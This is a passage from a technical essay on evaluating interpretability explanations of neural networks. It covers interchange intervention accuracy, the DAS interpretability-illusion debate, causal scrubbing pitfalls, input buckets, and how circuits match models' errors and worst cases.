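| Learned residual direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

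The learned MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, but swapping the entire layer slightly strengthened that preference. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part that later layers ignore. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. They called this an interpretability illusion. The residual direction passed the same test, and they consider it a faithful representation of the signal.

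Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group that developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object first to the definition. In the three-unit network, they apply the test to the third unit, which everyone agrees is the right one. Removing its disconnected part lowers the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the right unit too.

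That figure depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues swap along the shortened version. If it is rescaled to length one, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again and the third unit passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, with the same output. Either way, the test can't distinguish the third unit from the misleading direction in this tiny network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. They argue that it is meaningful in GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

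The second objection matters more to someone reading an IIA score. The disputed MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They contrast this with scores of around 85% they had obtained for the language model Alpaca, even on inputs unlike those used to train the alignment. The percentage of preference removed can be large even when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half the preference is gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often share one signal, so three components that each remove half the preference would together flip the answer. Both points are sound, but the GPT-2 example does not show a wrong algorithm getting a high IIA.

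Makelov and colleagues got high success rates in a second experiment, in which they made a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. The algorithm was also trivial, since it just returns the source's answer. Testing on held-out facts and using an algorithm with intermediate steps would have exposed these weaknesses.

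Later work has moved away from the word "illusion" towards measuring how much a learned direction adds. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare every learned swap with an untrained swap of the whole state at the same place. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. In the MLP layer of GPT-2, swapping the whole state had an effect of −8% and swapping the learned direction had an effect of 46.7%, so on this approximation the rest of the layer contributes about −55%.

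By the same standard, even the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has an inflated effect, since it flipped 74.8% of answers and the whole residual stream flipped only 54.8%. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute such excesses mainly to training objectives that keep rewarding a larger effect. On film reviews, a single direction that DAS had learned in the last state of a small language model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess in the last state disappeared across fourteen models.

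IIA can hide this kind of inflation when swapping the whole state already flips the answer, because the answer can't flip any further. When the whole-state swap fails to flip some answers, as in GPT-2, the inflation shows up in the score. Comparing IIA with the whole-state swap works only when the predicted answer is the source's own. For an algorithm that computes X + Y first, swapping the whole state gives the source's total, which is not what the algorithm predicts.

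### Errors that cancel

Unlike IIA, which counts exact matches, some tests of an explanation measure average error. Causal scrubbing, for example, replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the network's average error on the task should stay the same. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives two examples in which a wrong hypothesis passes because the replacements improve some outputs and worsen others by the same amount.

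In the first example, inputs are two bits, and the right answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The model always outputs the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit. Causal scrubbing then replaces the first bit with a random one, and the model is still wrong half the time, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though it misdescribes the model on two of the four inputs.

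The model in the second example does better than chance. It adds up a list of numbers that ends in 1 or −1, but its total is always 2 too high. The hypothesis is that it ignores the last number. Randomly replacing that number with 1 or −1 leaves the error at 2 in half of the cases, reduces it to 0 in a quarter and raises it to 4 in a quarter, so the average is still 2. Random labels would give an average error of 6.

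Exact-match IIA doesn't fail in this way. It counts each swap only as a match or a mismatch, so a large success on one swap can't offset a failure on another. In the two-bit example, swapping the second bit leaves the model's output at the base's first bit, while the algorithm predicts the source's second bit. These two bits match in half of all pairs, which is no better than a swap that does nothing, so the corrected score is 0. In the adding example, the model's total always differs from the sum of the earlier numbers by 1 or 3, so IIA is 0.

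The post recommends looking at the error on each input separately, which would have shown that both hypotheses were false. The same advice applies to average effect sizes, including the percentages of preference removed in GPT-2. A commenter adds that "false hypotheses can make true predictions", which is also true of IIA. Requiring exact matches prevents errors from cancelling out, but it can't distinguish between two algorithms that agree on everything tested.

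### What has to accompany 0.85

Before treating a score of 0.85 as evidence for an algorithm, an auditor needs to know how often the swaps succeeded when they should have changed the answer, and what the same search scored on an untrained copy of the network. The auditor also needs to know the type of alignment and its number of dimensions, because these determine how easily the search can produce a high score when the network doesn't use the algorithm. The score must come from pairs whose content wasn't used to train the alignment, and the auditor must compare it with the scores of rival algorithms that have a similar amount of structure. The number of alignments tried matters too, since the best of many can score well by chance.

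In the original DAS experiments, an algorithm that checks only whether the first pair of objects is equal scored 0.85. If the first pair is equal in half of the inputs, the baseline is 0.5 and the corrected score is 0.70. The alignment was also trained on the swaps used to test it, so the score on new swaps could well be lower. The algorithm that compares both pairs scored higher in the same layer. Given these figures, the 0.85 is no reason to prefer the algorithm that checks only the first pair.

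## How failed swaps are distributed over inputs

Even an algorithm that passes all these checks may fail 15% of its swaps. How reliable it is for a new input depends partly on which inputs those failures involve. IIA doesn't show this because it is an average over pairs of inputs, and very different patterns of failure can have the same average.

### Three patterns with the same score

Suppose a researcher tests every ordered pair of 1,000 inputs and 85% of the swaps succeed.

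The failures may be spread evenly, so that 15% of each input's swaps fail. Knowing the input then doesn't help us judge how well the algorithm describes the model's behaviour on it, and there is no region of inputs where we can fully rely on the algorithm.

Alternatively, 78 of the 1,000 inputs (7.8%) may be bad, meaning that every swap involving them fails, while all other swaps succeed. A swap then succeeds only if both the base and the source are good, which happens in 0.922² = 0.85 of pairs. The 15% failure rate is almost double the share of bad inputs because a bad input makes a swap fail whether it is the base or the source. The algorithm describes the other 92.2% of inputs perfectly.

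The inputs may instead form two groups, of 82 and 918, with swaps that succeed within each group and fail between them. The score is then 0.082² + 0.918² = 0.85. This could happen if a network stored X + Y as a positive number for most inputs and as a negative number for the rest, and separately recorded which sign it had used. A swap that copied the number without this record would work only between inputs that used the same sign.

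Swapping an input with itself is the same as running the network normally. If these swaps follow the same pattern as the others, the algorithm predicts 85% of the network's ordinary outputs when failures are spread evenly, 92.2% when some inputs are bad, and 100% when there are two groups, because an input is always in the same group as itself. If the network and the algorithm are both always correct, the pattern matters only as evidence of how the network reaches its answers.

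Calculating a separate success rate for each input would show whether failures are spread evenly across inputs. It is harder to tell whether a minority of inputs are bad or the inputs form two groups, because in both cases most inputs succeed in about 92% of their swaps. The clearest difference is in swaps between two members of the minority, which all fail if those inputs are bad and all succeed if they form a group. A random sample of 1,000 swaps would include only six or seven of these. Asiaee warns that informal evaluations can miss rare but important failures, and here they could miss the swaps that best distinguish the two patterns.

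### The interchangeability graph

Researchers can see how failed swaps are distributed by testing every pair of inputs in a sample and drawing the results as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In the procedure that *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes, each input that the network answers correctly becomes a node. The researchers swap each pair in both directions and join the two inputs with an edge only if the network agrees with the algorithm both times. A sample of 512 inputs has 130,816 pairs, so testing even one variable takes 261,632 swaps.

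A clique is a set of inputs in which every pair is joined by an edge. No swap within a clique fails, so the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network on those inputs. The graph's density is the share of pairs with an edge. It can be lower than IIA, because a failure in either direction removes the edge. With an IIA of 0.85, the density is 85% if every failing pair fails in both directions, and 70% if every failing pair fails in only one.

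The three patterns produce very different graphs. For even failures, the table assumes that each swap fails at random, independently of the others.

| Pattern of failures | Density | Largest clique among 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 72% | about 28 |
| 78 bad inputs | 85% | 922 |
| Groups of 82 and 918 | 85% | 918 |

A clique of 28 is the largest that chance is likely to produce at that density. Geiger, Richardson and Potts made a similar comparison in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020), an early use of the method. They studied how BERT, a language model, judges whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. "This is a tree" follows from "this is an elm", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction. Their algorithm stores the relation between the two words and reverses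 it if the sentences contain "not".

They ran about seven million swaps, covering every pair of 2,678 inputs, and found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 inputs. If each pair had an edge with probability one half, the expected number of cliques with k members would be

$$\binom{2678}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2},$$

which is below 10⁻⁸ for any k above 20. Chance can't explain these cliques, but together they contain only 9% of the inputs. The search was also a quick approximate one at a single place in the network, so larger cliques may exist.

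A clique can also be large for the trivial reason that the variable has the same value for all its members, in which case no swap between them should change the output. Geiger, Richardson and Potts therefore required both word relations to occur in a clique. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* requires at least one swap that changes the algorithm's answer. This is a weak requirement, since a clique of 499 inputs with one value and a single input with another would meet it.

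A single failed swap can keep a large set of inputs from being a clique, and there is no known efficient way to find the largest clique in every graph. *Bucketing the Good Apples* therefore looks for near-cliques, which have at least 98% of their possible edges. The search starts separately from each of the ten best-connected inputs and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the density highest, stopping when any addition would take it below 98%. The largest set found becomes a bucket. The researchers remove it from the graph and may search again. The inputs left over form the bucket of poorly explained inputs.

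A new input is not in this graph, because nobody has swapped it with another input. So the last step is to train a classifier that predicts an input's bucket from its features. Some classifiers use properties that a person can read off the input. Others use features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Someone without access to the model's activations can use only the first kind.

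### Combining algorithms

To work out what a 70% success rate means, Pîslar and colleagues use a similar graph and let different algorithms explain different inputs. A combined algorithm divides the inputs into sets and assigns one simple algorithm to each set. For example, it could add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is from 4 to 6, and add all three numbers at once when X is larger. Only the assigned algorithm's variables are active for a given input.

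A combined algorithm can assign some inputs to the trivial algorithm, which always scores perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues define a combined algorithm's strength as the share of inputs it assigns to other algorithms. Strength trades off against faithfulness, which they measure by IIA. A combined algorithm that uses only the trivial algorithm has perfect faithfulness but zero strength. Assigning every input to one detailed algorithm gives full strength, with faithfulness equal to that algorithm's IIA.

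Each detailed algorithm has its own graph, in which the edge between two inputs has weight 1 if swaps succeed in both directions, 0.5 if only one succeeds, and 0 if neither does. The average weight over all pairs is the IIA for swaps between different inputs. The researchers choose a minimum average weight, then add inputs in order of how well connected they are, for as long as the average stays above it. They find the algorithm that covers the most inputs, assign those inputs to it, and continue the search with the rest.

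In a small example from their appendix, a graph of eight inputs has 28 pairs with a total weight of 8, for a score of 0.29. With a minimum of 0.4, the search keeps five inputs, which score 0.45. The algorithm and the network are the same, and the score rises only because the search dropped three inputs.

The main results come from two tasks on GPT-2 small. In the addition task, combinations covered more inputs than any of their component algorithms when the required score was 0.9 or higher. The second task is evaluating logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". Each input sets the truth values of X and Y, chooses "and" or "or", and includes or omits "not" in three places. This makes 64 possible inputs, and the model answers all of them correctly. One can evaluate the example by working out the bracket and then negating it, or by moving the outer "not" inside, which turns the formula into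 "X or not Y".

At layer 10, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs at perfect faithfulness. Combining an algorithm that stores X with one that stores X after applying its own "not" raised coverage to 75%. Another combination reached 88%. One of its variables records whether X has a "not" directly in front of it, and the other stores X after applying both that "not" and the outer one.

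When the required score was 0.8, every algorithm covered all 64 inputs, with or without combination, so each single algorithm must have had an overall IIA of at least 0.8. This is a reason for caution about a score of 0.85, because algorithms scoring above 0.8 had a perfect record on only about half of the inputs, as far as this search could find. With 78 bad inputs out of 1,000, perfect coverage would have been 92.2%.

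The figures of 75% and 88% are less impressive than they look, because the search assigned inputs to algorithms after seeing which swaps succeeded and didn't count swaps between inputs assigned to different algorithms. If a combination covered 56 of the 64 inputs in two sets of 28, its perfect score would be based on only 37.5% of the possible swaps. The assignment also needn't follow any rule that a person could state. This doesn't matter when the researchers have tested all 64 inputs, but on a larger task the assignment gives no way to tell which algorithm applies to a new input.

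### A hidden condition in a logic task

*Bucketing the Good Apples* applies the full procedure, including the classifier, to three tasks. The simplest uses the formula from earlier, "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are conditions on a row of six symbols, such as r being true if the second and fourth symbols match. The researchers deliberately started with an algorithm whose only variable is the final answer. They aligned it with an early point in GPT-2 small, where the IIA was about 0.78.

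The graph split into two buckets according to whether "p and q" was true. When "p and q" is false, the answer is r, so a part of the network that carries only r can look like one that carries the answer.

If the aligned part carries only r, a swap gives the network the source's r but leaves the base's p and q in place. The algorithm predicts the source's answer, so the network's answer differs from the prediction only when the source's r is false and "p and q" is true for exactly one of the two inputs. Since each condition is true half the time, this happens in 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75% of pairs. The IIA would then be 0.81, close to the 0.78 that the researchers measured.

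This is a milder version of the two-group pattern, because half of the swaps between groups still succeed. More than a fifth of the swaps fail, but the algorithm predicts 99.7% of the network's ordinary outputs.

The failures revealed what the algorithm was missing. After adding "p and q" as a variable, the researchers found a later point in the model where it could be swapped almost perfectly. They then aligned this variable with an earlier point, where the failures separated inputs by the value of p. Classifiers trained on the truth values and classifiers trained on autoencoder features mostly assigned unseen inputs to the same buckets.

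However, the bucket where "p and q" is true deserves less confidence than the other. The answer is true for every input in it, so no swap within the bucket should change the output. A part of the network that did nothing would get the same high score there.

### Position in a list

The second task is entity binding, keeping track of which things in a text belong together. The prompt lists ten facts of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and ends with a question about who filled one of the containers. Under the positional hypothesis, the network locates the cup in, say, the fourth fact, and then retrieves the person in the fourth fact. Gemma-2-2B answers more than 98% of these prompts correctly.

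Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found where this hypothesis fails. They designed swaps for which competing explanations predict different answers. In one example, the base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim. The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. They copied the activations at the end of the source prompt into the base run.

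- If the activations carry a position, the network answers "jam", the second item in the base.
- If they carry the name in the question, it answers "ale", which is what Ann loves in the base. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism.
- If they carry a pointer to the source's answer, it answers "pie". This is the reflexive mechanism.

With 20 facts in the list, position alone controlled the answer at the beginning and end, but it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from facts close to the predicted position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for the imprecise position signal.

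Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in one algorithm, which gives each fact i in the list a score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the facts chosen by position, by name and by pointer. The first term is a bell curve around the position, and its width σ depends on where that position is in the list. The other two terms each add weight to a single fact. The weights and widths come from fitting the formula to swaps on Gemma-2-2B.

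The combined algorithm's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the network's, where 1 means identical distributions. Using position alone gave only 0.44, less than the 0.50 from giving every fact the same probability. The researchers first averaged the network's probabilities over 150 swaps for each combination of positions, so the 0.95 is not a success rate on individual prompts. The broader pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They studied two tasks in all nine models and ten tasks in two of them.

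*Bucketing the Good Apples* recovered the same failure from the graph of 512 prompts with ten facts each. Only 24% of pairs agreed in both directions, so the overall IIA must have been between 24% and 62%, depending on how often swaps worked in only one direction. Positions 1, 2, 3 and 10 dominated the well-explained bucket, and positions 4 to 9 dominated the other. Unlike the trivial bucket in the logic task, the well-explained bucket contains several positions, so many of its swaps should change the answer.

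The researchers tested two classifiers on unseen prompts. One used only the position of the fact in question, and swaps within its predicted good bucket had an IIA of 90% and a density of 81%. The other used autoencoder features and reached 98% and 97%. These percentages measure how well the positional algorithm worked inside the predicted buckets, not how often the classifiers put a prompt in the right bucket.

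An outside party could apply the position rule by reading the prompt. For prompts that the rule classes as middle-of-list, they would know not to rely on the positional algorithm to explain how the network reaches its answer. They could still use the algorithm to predict ordinary answers, which the network nearly always gets right.

### Cities and languages

In the third task, Llama-3.1-8B completes sentences such as "People in Paris speak". The researchers looked for a subspace that carries a city's language but not its country, continent, time zone or coordinates. The IIA was only 14.3% on held-out pairs, and about 10% of pairs in the graph had an edge.

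The search found two dense buckets, one almost entirely of English-speaking cities and the other of Spanish-speaking cities. Swaps within each of these buckets succeeded about 98% of the time. The remaining cities formed a third bucket with a very low score. A classifier using autoencoder features assigned unseen cities to the three buckets with 90% accuracy.

The 98% is weak evidence for the explanation, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer as "English", and so would swapping a subspace that has no effect on the answer. Swaps between different languages are a better test, and they usually failed. *Bucketing the Good Apples* likewise concludes that the subspace doesn't represent language in general. Reporting only that the explanation was 98% faithful for English-speaking cities would suggest the opposite.

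### Groups that differ in appearance only

Research on circuits also suggests that one good score can come from several mechanisms. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is supposed to produce a behaviour by itself when neutral values replace the rest. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition and entity-binding problems. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit preserved 92% of the model's preference for the right answer on addition and 70% on entity binding. Circuits found on only one task scored 0.12 or less on the other, so the good scores on the mixture came from a circuit that combined two mechanisms.

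The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared the circuits for 136 pairs of task variants, which differed in details such as wording or the number of people in a sentence. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did. For entity binding in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for the first position scored 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth.

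However, swaps between inputs that look different don't always fail. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences of common or rare words. In every model, the success rates of swaps between frequency groups and swaps within them differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Circuits found on one group also worked almost as well on the others, although the search had found different circuits for different word frequencies, which seemed to suggest separate mechanisms.

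As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two different rules, depending on the first symbol of the prompt. Their circuit analysis detected the difference in all six networks that demonstrably used separate components for the rules. An auditor therefore can't assume that an explanation will fail on rare words, or that two circuits with different parts are two mechanisms. Swaps between the groups can show whether the mechanisms differ.

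### From buckets to new inputs

Failed swaps were spread very unevenly over inputs in all three tasks in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, so we can't assume an even spread. Whether buckets can replace that assumption depends on how well they generalise beyond the graph that produced them.

All of these tasks are simple, with templated prompts and mostly one variable at a time. *Bucketing the Good Apples* says that large buckets may be hard to find when several variables interact, because small errors add up. The number of swaps also grows with the square of the number of inputs, which limits the sample and makes rare kinds of input easy to miss. Inputs chosen to break the explanation may not be in the sample at all.

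The search also chooses buckets because their swaps succeeded, so a high score inside a bucket is partly a result of the selection. Even if 15% of swaps failed at random, a search among 1,000 inputs could find a few dozen whose swaps with each other nearly all succeed. Testing new swaps between unseen inputs removes this bias, so the classifier results for entity binding are more convincing than the score inside the original bucket.

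But those unseen inputs came from the same source as the rest. The entity-binding prompts all used one sentence pattern, ten facts, and the same short lists of people, containers and liquids. A rule that works for new combinations of these may fail for a longer list or a different kind of text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the boundary moves when filler sentences are added between the facts in a related task. The positional mechanism at first behaved much as before, but with 10,000 tokens of filler (a token is a word or part of a word), the position signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except at the first fact. The rule that positions 1, 2, 3 and 10 are safe would then be wrong about positions 2 and 3.

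## The model's own mistakes, rare inputs and chosen worst cases

An auditor can often guess what a network will do on easy, common inputs without knowing how it works, because the network will usually be right. A prediction is more useful when the network is about to make a mistake, when the input is unusual, or when someone has picked the input to cause trouble. An explanation that scores well on average could fail in all of these cases. Most of the evidence on whether explanations do comes from tests of circuits, not from IIA, so how much it tells us about an IIA of 0.85 depends on how similar the two tests are.

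### How circuit tests differ from swaps

Both tests copy activations from one run into another, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes both. In one example of its IIA test, the base is "17+25=", the source is "30+47=", and the swapped variable records whether there is a one to carry. The base has a carry and the source doesn't, so after the swap the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42. The swap succeeds if the network also outputs 32.

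In the circuit test, researchers leave the circuit alone and replace the activations outside it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, counts the test as a success if the model's predictions barely change. IIA instead tests whether changing one part has the predicted effect. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) classes the circuit test as a kind of interchange intervention when the replacement values come from another input.

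A circuit tested against a network produces its own output, which may match the network's wrong answer. If the test instead uses an algorithm that is always correct, the algorithm's agreement with the network's errors on ordinary runs is zero by definition.

Another difference is that a circuit test switches off any influence on the answer that the circuit leaves out. In a swap, the rest of the network keeps running, so that influence can still make the swap fail. The percentages from circuit tests therefore don't carry over to IIA. But both scores are averages over inputs, so either can be high even when an explanation fails on a small group of them.

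### Circuits that miss the model's errors

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often circuits give the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. On a prompt the model gets wrong, the circuit counts as agreeing only if it gives the same wrong answer.

Their main task was name completion in GPT-2 small. In "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is Sara. The researchers compared only the model's scores for the two names. The wrong name scored higher on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, or 0.9%.

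They tested a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and three circuits found by automated searches. In the main comparison they used mean ablation, which replaces the activation of each component outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences in which no name repeats.

| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
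|---|---|---|
| 26 heads chosen by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| 402 connections left after step-by-step removal | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| 6,498 connections ranked by estimated importance | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| About 260 connections selected by training | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two possible answers, so tossing a coin would match half of the model's errors. The circuits did worse because they usually gave the right name where the model gave the wrong one.

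Overall agreement hides this almost completely. The hand-picked circuit matches the model on 98.8% of all prompts because the model's errors are so rare. But always predicting the right name, without using a circuit, would match the model on 99.1%, which is better than any of the four circuits.

All three automated searches tried to match the model's complete output distribution, including on prompts it got wrong, so a reward for correct answers doesn't explain why the circuits match the model's wrong answers less often. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain it either. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still matched 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

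In a follow-up on name completion, Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on errors in the search to half of the total. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. In 1,000 ordinary prompts, that means about two more matched errors and about 76 fewer matched right answers.

### Exceptions and close calls

Some circuits did reproduce errors well. In one task, a small four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function by choosing the name of the next argument from 14 candidates. It is wrong 35% of the time. One automated circuit matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers.

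However, the gap can also be small because agreement is low even on right answers. For a hand-built circuit on the same task, the gap shrank from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points when the researchers replaced activations with ones from another input instead of average activations, mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

Errors may also be hard to reproduce because the model's scores for its top two answers are almost equal. A small disturbance can then change which answer scores higher, whether or not the original answer was right. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a right answer that had nearly the same margin between the top two scores.

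On the science questions, the difference in margins explained much of the gap between right answers and errors, and sometimes all of it. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of the right answers whose margins were similar to those of the errors. It matched 54.9% of the errors, so it did slightly better on errors than on right answers with similar margins. In other cases a gap remained after accounting for margins, including one of 15 to 21 points for some Gemma circuits on an easier set of questions.

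Margins explained little in name completion. In the paired sample, the hand-picked circuit still matched 94.9% of the model's right answers but 14.8% of its errors. These errors come from something the circuit leaves out, not merely from a small margin between two names.

### Restoring the missing heads

To find out what the hand-picked circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add to it. They considered every head in the model at various positions in the sentence, and rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors without losing many right answers. The final extension had 63 additions, each a particular head at a particular position.

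They then tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The extension raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on right answers from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random extensions with a similar structure agreed on 17.3% to 41.3% of errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name until it lost as many right answers as the extension did raised agreement on errors to only 20.4%. The improvement therefore didn't come only from making the circuit bigger or more prone to error.

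The extension matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers. This net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000 raised overall agreement by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the average does not show the fivefold improvement on errors.

Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence, which should be irrelevant. In the sentence about Sara and Courtney, where the model answers "Courtney", the object is a bone. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with what those heads would have taken from the word "snack", the model gave the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The usual explanation of the task, in which the model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one, gives the object no role.

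The case study covers one circuit for one task. In a further check with 5,200 prompts, the extension lowered agreement on right answers by 0.85 points, a larger drop than before. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer as the model for a different reason.

### The worst pairs in a million

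Two years earlier, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had found signs that objects matter in the same task. They examined three published circuits on the inputs where each circuit differed most from its model. The circuits were the hand-picked one for name completion, one for the Python task, and one for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17", where the model has to supply a later year.

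They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the circuit gives every possible next word the same probability as the model does. If the model is almost certain of its answer, a divergence of d means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about e⁻ᵈ. They ran each circuit on a million pairs, each with a test input and another input that supplied the replacement activations.

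| Circuit | Average, similar inputs | Worst, similar inputs | Average, any inputs | Worst, any inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python arguments | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The first two columns use pairs matched as in the original studies. In name completion, for example, both sentences in a pair mention the same place and object. For an answer to which the model gives a probability of nearly 100%, the average of 0.59 corresponds to a probability of about 55%, and the worst case to about 0.015%. The last two columns allow any pairing, which is a harsher test.

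The inputs on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model output "Stephen", while the circuit output "Jacob". The circuit did especially badly on sentences with a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. For the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs in the harsher test used the same replacement input, which had an argument called "file".

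The later-year circuit did much better, which shows that bad worst cases are not inevitable. Even in its ten worst cases in the harsher test, its most likely answer matched the model's.

These figures are the worst found in a random sample, not in a search for bad inputs, so the true worst cases could be worse. The researchers calculate that 31,236 independent pairs are enough to set an upper limit on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence, but that limit doesn't cover the worst 0.1% of pairs.

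*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested whether a circuit does better than its full model on about half of all inputs, as it should if any differences between them are random. Two circuits that programmers had built into a network by hand passed, but all four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models failed, including the three above.

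### Circuits found on different inputs

If a model handles unusual inputs with different components, a circuit found on typical inputs will miss those components. Whether the components differ from one input to the next depends on how finely researchers divide the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. They then measured what share of each circuit's parts appeared in at least half of the other circuits.

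The median was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons. The model seems to process nearly all examples alike at the level of heads and blocks, but each one differently at the level of neurons.

The coarse agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the shared components are largely general-purpose. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The model could use these same components on a rare input and still compute the answer in an unusual way.

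The components in a circuit also depend on the method used to find it. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task, the resulting circuits shared 23% of their combined components. With one of these methods, circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Comparing lists of components is therefore a poor way to find inputs that an explanation misses.

Testing a circuit on other inputs is more informative. Rai and colleagues' circuits often failed on other variants of the same task. They warn that averaging over a whole dataset may recover only part of a mechanism that the model uses on just a few examples. They propose first grouping examples by which connections seem important, then finding a circuit for each group.

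The grouping worked best for the seven pairs of variants that differed most, where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. In those pairs, at least 87% of examples ended up in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For the other pairs, it didn't consistently separate the variants better than random grouping did. The variants in each mixture were also equally common, so the experiment doesn't show that grouping would find a few odd examples among thousands of ordinary ones.

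### A failing class of one in a thousand

Suppose that an algorithm fails on every input of a certain kind, and that this kind makes up 1 in 1,000 inputs. The probability that a random test of 1,000 inputs includes none of them is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Suppose the model and the high-level algorithm disagree on a rare kind of input that makes up one in every 1,000. If a test of 1,000 inputs includes exactly one of these, it lowers the measured agreement by only 0.1 percentage points. A test needs 2,995 randomly drawn inputs to have a 95% chance of including even one, and a single failure would hardly reveal a pattern.

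In an IIA test, each swap involves two inputs, so the rare kind affects about 0.2% of swaps. If all of these fail and 85% of the other swaps succeed, the score falls only from 0.85 to 0.848. The rare failures are also hard to notice among the others, because about 150 of every 1,000 swaps fail anyway and only about two involve the rare kind. Those two would stand out if the score were near 1, since few other swaps would fail.

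A large number of swaps can also make a test look more thorough than it is. The search for buckets in *Bucketing the Good Apples* compares inputs pair by pair. A sample of 512 inputs would give 130,816 pairs, but the probability that none of the 512 is of the rare kind is 0.60. Testing more pairs of the same inputs would not reduce that probability.

How much this matters depends on who supplies the new inputs. If the rare kind is as common as it was in the test, it causes one wrong prediction in 1,000. An adversary can send only the rare kind, and then all of the algorithm's predictions are wrong.

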